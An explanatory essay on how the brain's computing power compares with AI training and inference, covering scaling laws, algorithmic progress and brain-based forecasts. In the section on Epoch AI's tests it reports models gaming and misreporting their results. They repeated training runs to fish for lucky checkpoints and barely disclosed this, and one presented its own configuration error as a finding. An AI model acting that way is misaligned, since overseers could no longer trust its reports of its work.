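A full list of the human brain's connections would take up about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even if the genome described nothing except the brain. Zador rounds this up to a factor of a million. A roundworm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list of its connections needs about 7 kilobytes, and individual worms do have nearly identical wiring. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, perhaps by repeating one small circuit across the cortex.

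Compact rules can still pass on a lot of ability. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this by using a small "genome" to generate a much larger set of connection strengths for artificial networks. Some of these networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. Human face recognition may work in a similar way. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

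If evolution explains the gap, people should learn quickly where their ancestors faced the same problem, and about as slowly as AI where they did not. People do learn quickly to walk and recognise faces, but they also learn quickly to do things their distant ancestors never did. They learn to drive in tens of hours of practice, and they learn to program from far less code than a model is trained on. Vocabulary can't be innate either, since a baby will learn whichever language the people nearby speak. The genome's most important contribution to such skills may therefore be a good general way of learning. Zador points out that the wiring for vision and hearing is quite similar, as one would expect if evolution had found something widely useful.

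### Better learning, bigger networks or more facts

A second explanation is that brains have a better learning method. If so, engineers could find this method, or one as good, and then train a model from scratch to a child's level on a child's data. The method would also have to be compact, since its instructions fit in the genome. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes expects that a small team could work out the important parts by trial and error.

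BabyLM gives this explanation some support. Changing a model's design or the task it was trained on raised scores more than presenting easy text before hard text, the most popular approach. Charpentier and colleagues did not see a strong relation between the FLOP used in training and the final score in either text-only track, so method mattered more than computation at this scale. However, all the entries were tiny by current standards, and after three rounds none had closed the gap with people.

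The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that the brain's learning method may be nothing special and that its advantage is size. Under a 2022 rule known as Chinchilla scaling, the best-performing model for a given amount of computation trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger networks learn more from each example but need more computation to run. By this kind of rule, a brain with 10^14 synapses would ideally learn for millions of years. People die long before that, so evolution produced a huge network that sees very little data.

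Byrnes thinks Shulman's idea is probably partly right but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's capacity for memories is much smaller than its synapse count suggests. Many human skills also level off after some years of practice, which would be odd in a network that had barely begun training. And a rule derived from language models may not apply to the cortex, which probably learns differently. Researchers could test Shulman's idea by checking whether a very large network learns much more from 100 million words than a small one, provided they can stop it from merely memorising them. BabyLM entries with about 100 million parameters are too small to test this.

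The last explanation is that the comparison is unfair to models, because they learn far more. A person who speaks two languages and knows one profession does not know the plots of most novels, the tax rules of dozens of countries or the Latin names of beetles. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 held 100 times as much of this kind of knowledge as any person. If so, that would account for much of the extra text. On this view, models should need little data to learn grammar and basic understanding, and most of their training should go on facts. The BabyLM grammar scores fit this well, and so do the near-chance scores for world knowledge, except that the test covers everyday matters that small children understand. Breadth of knowledge also can't explain why a model trained on as many words as a 12-year-old has heard is worse at conversation than the child.

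These explanations overlap, and the evidence does not isolate any one of them. Extra facts probably explain much of the difference between trillions of words and billions. The shortfall at 100 million words must have another cause, and the candidates are a better learning method, a larger network, and experience that doesn't come from text. AI's early learning may also partly replace what evolution did for people. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that models develop the circuits for picking up a new task from examples in their input only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. BabyLM models stop training before that point, but large models pass it and can then learn some new tasks from a handful of examples, as people can.

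### The cost of learning against the cost of thinking

Byrnes notes that a newborn takes 20 years to become a competent 20-year-old engineer, so the learning takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he quotes a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training might use several hundred million times as much computation as running the finished system for a year. That ratio is about seven orders of magnitude larger than the human one. The comparison does not depend on the brain's FLOP/s, because the same unknown speed applies to both the learning and the work.

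Karnofsky's figure is a forecast for human-level AI, apparently based on language models. The ratio for current models is lower but still far above 20. Running Kimi K2 for a year at 50 tokens a second would take about 10^20 FLOP, and training it took about 30,000 times as much. The forecast is higher partly because of the Chinchilla rule. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computation to run, but under this rule it should also train on ten times as much text, so training it takes a hundred times as much computation.

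If the ratio for human-level AI is close to the brain's, almost any large data centre has enough computing power to train it. If the ratio is close to Karnofsky's, a company could easily have the hardware to run such a system but no realistic way to train it. The table shows how long SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, running at peak speed, would take to train a system that needs as many FLOP/s to run as a brain. It uses 300 million for Karnofsky's ratio.

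| Speed needed to run the system | Training time if the ratio is 20 | Training time if the ratio is 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10^13 FLOP/s) | 3 seconds | 1.4 years |
| Central (10^15) | 5 minutes | 140 years |
| High (10^17) | 8 hours | 14,000 years |
| Extreme (10^21) | 9 years | 140 million years |

At the central value, training takes anywhere from minutes to more than a century, depending on the learning ratio. The ratio affects training time more than the whole difference between the low and high estimates of the brain's speed does. The short times in the middle column assume a learning method as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has yet. If the ratio can be that low, the obstacle is finding such a method rather than building more hardware. The short times also assume that the system could take in 20 years of experience in minutes, which might be possible with recorded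 or simulated experience but not with practice on a real robot.

Byrnes thinks that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for a human-level system. He concludes that, with a ratio of 20, such a system could be trained on ordinary gaming hardware. On his figures, a hundred RTX 4090 cards could do the arithmetic in about three months. Jacob Cannell expects training to need more like a thousand graphics chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

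## What can AI do with more computing power, and what does more not fix?

If a lack of computing power limits AI, its failures should become rarer as people add more. Developers can add computing power during training, by making a model larger and giving it more text, and users can add it afterward by letting the model work longer on a question.

### Diminishing returns in training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens of text it has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

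Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training texts grow. The 2022 study behind the Chinchilla rule described this with a formula, known as a scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one. The loss can't fall below 1.69, because some of any text is unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss is 1.94. Each further row of the table has ten times as many parameters and tokens, so it takes a hundred times as much computation.

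| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^21 | 2.18 | |
| 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before. The last row would take about six times the computation estimated for training GPT-6 Astra. The formula's constants depend on the text and the model's design, so it shows the general pattern but doesn't give the loss of any current system.

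A small fall in loss can still bring large gains in ability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques only harness what a model has learned by predicting text. But the formula does not show which abilities come with which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted the link.

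### Working longer on the same question

A trained model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many steps in a single token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there.

A model can also make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

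1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and 44 attempts give it a 99 per cent chance. Repeated attempts are useful only if the user can tell which one is right, for instance by running a program's tests. They also don't help with problems the AI has no chance of solving on any attempt.

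METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests how common such problems are. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every success could be recognised, repeated attempts would therefore raise the share of tasks it solves from about half to about two-thirds. Many more attempts might solve a few more tasks, since METR normally makes only six per task and could miss a small chance of success.

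In July 2026, METR (2026) measured what a larger budget achieves on a harder problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time. People have already worked on it a great deal, and interviews with two frequent contributors implied that each further 1 per cent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. METR set AI agents to work on a version that trained in 85.56 seconds and plotted their speed gains against spending on tokens and experiments.

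The agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because their gains shrank faster as spending rose. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that people began to do better than the agents at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. At METR's rate, a person would gain about 1.2 per cent for $3,000 and 4 per cent for $10,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their scores rose as they spent more, but the gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. On this problem, using a better model helped more than giving a worse one a bigger budget. The estimates for people are rough, and METR did not test people and agents working together.

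Rising costs can reflect larger tasks rather than poor returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a task twice as long also costs twice as much when a person does it. Returns become poor when a model has reached its limit and each small gain takes much more computation than the last.

Some tests also give agents too few resources. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a test that gives an agent ten hours on a graphics chip to improve a language model. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. In another test, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. Results like these may understate what the models could do with more computation.

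### How much comes from better methods?

After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

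This gain also came partly from computation, because o3 too writes long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress on three of four measures jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then continued two to three times as fast as before. But reasoning, reinforcement learning and heavier use of inference compute all spread within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects. Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. Its test gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no other tools, which may leave few ways to use extra computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

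Researchers can better isolate the effect of improved methods by measuring how much computation a fixed result takes as methods improve. For image recognition at the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, the computation needed fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the best-known estimate is a 22,000-fold fall between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures. It also cites an argument that the language estimate may be about ten times too high, because better methods and larger computing budgets tended to arrive together. Correcting for this would reduce the yearly fall to about twofold.

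Training efficiency may be improving faster for practical tasks. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates a gain of about 4.5-fold a year when reinforcement learning and better data are included, and somewhat less than threefold for pretraining loss alone. At the higher rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take about 10^24 in three years. A computer a hundred times too slow to train such a system today could then be nearly fast enough, without any new hardware.

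### Does better method itself depend on scale?

Gundlach and Fogelson's team doubts that small computers have gained nearly this much. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that most of the innovations saved less than half the computation. Together, the innovations cut the computation needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even after allowing for innovations they did not test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

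They then looked for methods that save a larger share of computation as models are trained with more of it. The most important was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they estimate that all the innovations together made training 3,360 times as efficient. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

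On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from using a few good ones with ever more computing power, and it would slow down if budgets stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory hardly mattered, and its value became clear only when models grew.

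The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. There is also evidence of large gains at small scale. METR reports that, by some measures, the speedrun's small model now trains 700 times as efficiently as GPT-2, the 2019 model it imitates. Some of that gain may come from better use of the chips, because contestants compete on training time, not FLOP. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares openly documented model families and finds a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a description. It attributes a twofold gain to one new training method, Muon.

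Both sides could be partly right, because the measured progress depends on which older model is the baseline. The gain over an LSTM grows as the computing budget increases, but Gundlach and Fogelson's team found that the gain over an early transformer stayed about the same at every size they tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

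### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

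More computing power alone is unlikely to explain this. In the worked example above, reducing loss by 0.12 took a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's code is a different kind of text, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but standard scaling laws predict that progress slows as loss falls. Cotra and colleagues discuss several possible causes and ask for data that could distinguish them. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee, speaking personally, said that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computation more efficiently.

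The forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks METR overlooked a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its research continued and its stock of chips grew. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply the accumulated research and chips all at once. The published data fit this well. Loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, part of the seven-fold speed-up is catching up and will not last. A newer internal OpenAI model has an even lower loss, but several successive increases in size would also produce that.

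The measurements rely on a small sample of code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact.

Overall capability did not break from its trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts text better may gain less from a long chain of reasoning than expected from its loss. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

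### When thousands of dollars were not enough

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could make a discovery of their own when given a lot of computing power. The target was SDPO, a method published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each received a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, and had to invent something better without internet access. If the chips were H100s running at peak speed, each model had about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which a brain would perform in eight months at the central working value.

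Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Sol's method also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15 per cent. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. The full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gives a figure of 2 per cent for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye do not count as a real improvement.

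The models used part of the budget to make their results look better. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, so random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. More computing power makes this easier, because more runs produce more lucky results.

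GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method. Astra scored highest of all the models by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Both evidently lacked research skill as well as ideas. However, Epoch AI tested only one discovery and did not vary the budget, so the result does not show that ten times as much computation would also have failed.

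A second test covers Epoch AI's everyday work, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning research. Staff grade the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them. In October, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six models tested met every requirement on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model does this kind of work.

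In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra was running an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. A higher limit would have fixed the runs, but the agent had to notice the mistake first. Other failures had nothing to do with computing power. Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow when it was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it crammed in too much information, whereas a human designer drew a clean and simple chart.

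### Tasks of up to 27 hours

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR built harder tasks for these measurements because its older set was unreliable above 16 hours.

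A model's 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also cannot do everything that a person can do in 27 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, include all the necessary information, and have answers that a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, so an experienced employee would often be faster.

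This explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's results. More computing power helps most on tasks where there is a way to measure success, because a developer can automatically reward millions of correct attempts in training, and an agent can test its work and try again at inference. No program can reliably check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running, so an agent that redoes such work can't reliably tell which version is better. In METR's follow-up research, agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole.

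### Robots and cars that cannot wait

A chatbot can take a minute to answer, but a self-driving car has to brake almost immediately. Vehicles and robots have to carry most of their computing hardware on board, because a radio link to a data centre adds delay and can fail.

By Nvidia's specifications, its Jetson Thor computer for robots performs about 5 × 10^14 8-bit FLOP/s and uses up to 130 watts. That is half a brain at the central working value and 50 brains at the low one. Its memory is a tighter limit, because it delivers only 273 gigabytes a second, about a thirtieth of what a B200 data-centre chip can read. A model with 10^11 one-byte parameters, all of them active, needs to read 100 gigabytes before it can produce a single output:

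100 ÷ 273 ≈ 0.37 seconds

In that time, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 10 metres. A robot that corrects its grip 200 times a second can read only 1.4 gigabytes for each correction, so its model can have at most 1.4 billion one-byte parameters.

Designers work around this by dividing the job between a large model and a small one. In 2025 the robot maker Figure described its Helix system, in which a model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. A second model, with only 80 million parameters, controls the movements 200 times a second. This works as long as the quick decisions are simple enough for the small model.

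A robot can be clumsy even when its on-board computer is fast enough. A developer can check whether hardware is the problem by letting the robot move slowly, or by connecting it to a larger computer in the laboratory. If it still cannot fold a shirt, a faster chip would not help, because the robot needs more training or a better method.

### Experiments that researchers cannot afford

Computing power also limits who can improve AI. The benchmark OpenRSI, now in preview, tests how well AI agents can improve realistic training projects, and its three sample tasks take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. A university group with eight H100s would need a month to run the smallest task and three and a half months to run the largest, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre could do the arithmetic for the largest in about a minute.

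Researchers can test many ideas on small models instead. Experiments on the speedrun's model are cheap, since one training run takes less than two minutes, yet they made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. METR thinks its agents ran them wastefully. The results may not carry over to large models. In an earlier note, from April, METR (2026) warns that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion. Muon, the method with the twofold gain, did carry over. It began in the speedrun, and Moonshot AI later used a version of it for Kimi K2. But for some pretraining ideas, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a large run to learn whether they work.

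If experiments are the bottleneck, they limit how far AI can speed up its own development, because even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence rules out the strongest version of this view, because additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting such a limit. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow research later, especially if the most valuable new methods work only at scales nobody has tried yet.

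## How have forecasts and capability assessments used the brain, and how have they fared?

Hans Moravec began forecasting human-level AI because his experiments needed more computing power than he could get. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations a second, a million times the speed of the mainframe. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers for a few billion dollars,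 but nobody tried.

### When would a cheap computer match a brain?

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected a crash programme, so he asked when ordinary progress would make enough computing power affordable. In a 1988 book he scaled up from the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed between 2020 and 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he raised the figure to 10^14 and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

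Ray Kurzweil assumed a faster brain and faster progress. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes his 1999 forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 device would match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Computerwoche printed a later timetable in which $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020.

| Forecast | Speed of a brain (operations a second) | Price | Date | What happened |
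|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | Met by 2020, when a V100 chip at about that price did 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | Nearly met in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $4,000 | 2019 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Kurzweil, later timetable | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 | Missed, and still about 25 times too high in 2022 |

The blog Future and Cosmos tested Kurzweil's 1999 forecast against an Apple desktop computer. That was a poor choice because graphics chips do far more arithmetic per dollar, but graphics chips fell short of the forecast too. The blog takes $4,000 in 1999 to be worth about $6,000 in 2019. At the price of a V100 graphics chip, that bought about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a three-hundredth of what Kurzweil expected. Gaming cards offered up to ten times more low-precision arithmetic per dollar, but they still fell short by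 a factor of more than 30.

Moravec's second forecast did much better. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money, and performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It is about eight times as fast with 8-bit numbers. But by Moravec's rule of one byte of memory for each instruction per second, the machine should also have had 100 terabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less.

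Human-level AI did not arrive when supercomputers reached the speed Moravec thought it required. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a review of forecasts by a research group that makes its own, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive on supercomputers in 2010 and on personal computers in 2030. Supercomputers passed his figure of 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech did it in 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. Moravec attributed the absence of human-level AI to researchers' lack of access to such machines. He had written in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available.

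He did foresee that developers would train a system once on a large computer and copy the result into many small ones. He guessed that the large computer might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has about four million times the peak speed of Nvidia's robot computer, so he greatly underestimated how much more powerful the training computer would be.

Moravec claimed more broadly that AI improves as quickly as its researchers get faster computers. He blamed the slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on the computing power available to a typical AI program, which stayed at about a million instructions a second. He also predicted that computers would master arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and only much later movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. This order has held up fairly well for physical skills, since AI is now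 very good at mathematics while robots that can do ordinary housework are still rare. It has held up less well for conversation, which chatbots could do before robots could tidy a room.

AI Futures Project thinks this kind of forecasting has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. Kurzweil has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on that date, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also used estimates of the brain's speed and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. All of these dates could still prove right.

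An accurate date would not show that the forecaster's estimate of the brain's computing power was right. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate is 200 times Moravec's from 1998. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a factor of 200 changes the date by less than eight years. Moravec's own estimate rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. Kurzweil's errors came mainly from the pace he assumed. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports the prediction in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations a second in the early 2030s. Reaching that level from what the RTX 4090 offered in 2022 would take about eight doublings in ten years.

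### From a brain's speed to a training cost

A cheap machine as fast as a brain is of little use without a trained model to run on it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report became known as Bio Anchors because it ties the computation needed for training to several biological quantities. Epoch AI has published a detailed guide to it.

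Most of the anchors assume that the model does about as much arithmetic as a brain in each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. Cotra set the model's number of parameters using the ratio of parameters to arithmetic in current networks, then used scaling laws to estimate how many data points it would need. She also had to guess how much experience goes into each data point, which she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, which is almost no time when the task is predicting the next word but may be months when it is writing a business plan.

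Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × data points

For example, a model that does 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^15 data points of 100 seconds each would take 10^32 FLOP to train. The table lists all six anchors and the training compute each implies with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by the age of 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
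| Short horizon | Up to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A long horizon, but only one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

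Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime figure is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years at the central working value. Cotra adjusted it upward partly because human-built devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken nearly enough computation to train a transformative model. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that they computed, on average, as fast as a roundworm. Spread over 600 million years, a total of 10^41 FLOP is only about 5,000 FLOP/s per ancestor.

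Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the computation needed. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

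### Why 2050 now looks late

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 and gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030. She had come to think that AI could set off rapid change by automating most of AI research, and that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such AI. She had also found that computing in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. None of these reasons came from neuroscience. A later update put her median at 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone.

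Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to a single input. Cotra expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of training methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. A later review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it grew 10.7-fold a year. Computing power grew 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold, while Cotra expected efficiency to grow by only about 30 per cent a year. She based that estimate mainly on the AlexNet study of image recognition, and wrote that she spent less time on it than on any other input.

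If transformative AI takes 10^35 FLOP with the methods of 2020, it takes 10^12 times as much as GPT-3 did. Starting from 2020, effective compute would grow that much by about 2042 at 3.6-fold a year, or by about 2032 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave 2043. Crox found that it gives 2030 with the new growth figures.

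Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by a factor of a billion, and effective compute grows that much in 16 years at Cotra's rate but in nine at the observed rate. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the horizon lengths, and adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast. However, no company can raise its spending several-fold a year for long, and once growth slows, the choice of anchor will matter more again.

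The anchors themselves remain largely untested. GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP to train. If methods have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is 70 times the lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor. The world has not yet changed as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, so on this estimate Cotra was right to give the lifetime anchor little weight. But the threefold rate is disputed, and if efficiency had improved by 30 per cent a year, GPT-6 Astra would not have reached even the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten praises the corrected model for giving a date close to what many people now expect, but agreement between two forecasts does not show that either is correct.

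### Does the brain's computation limit a machine's?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that a machine built differently from a brain may need a completely different amount of computation, so the amount the brain uses does not constrain it. He pointed out that the brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI should appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

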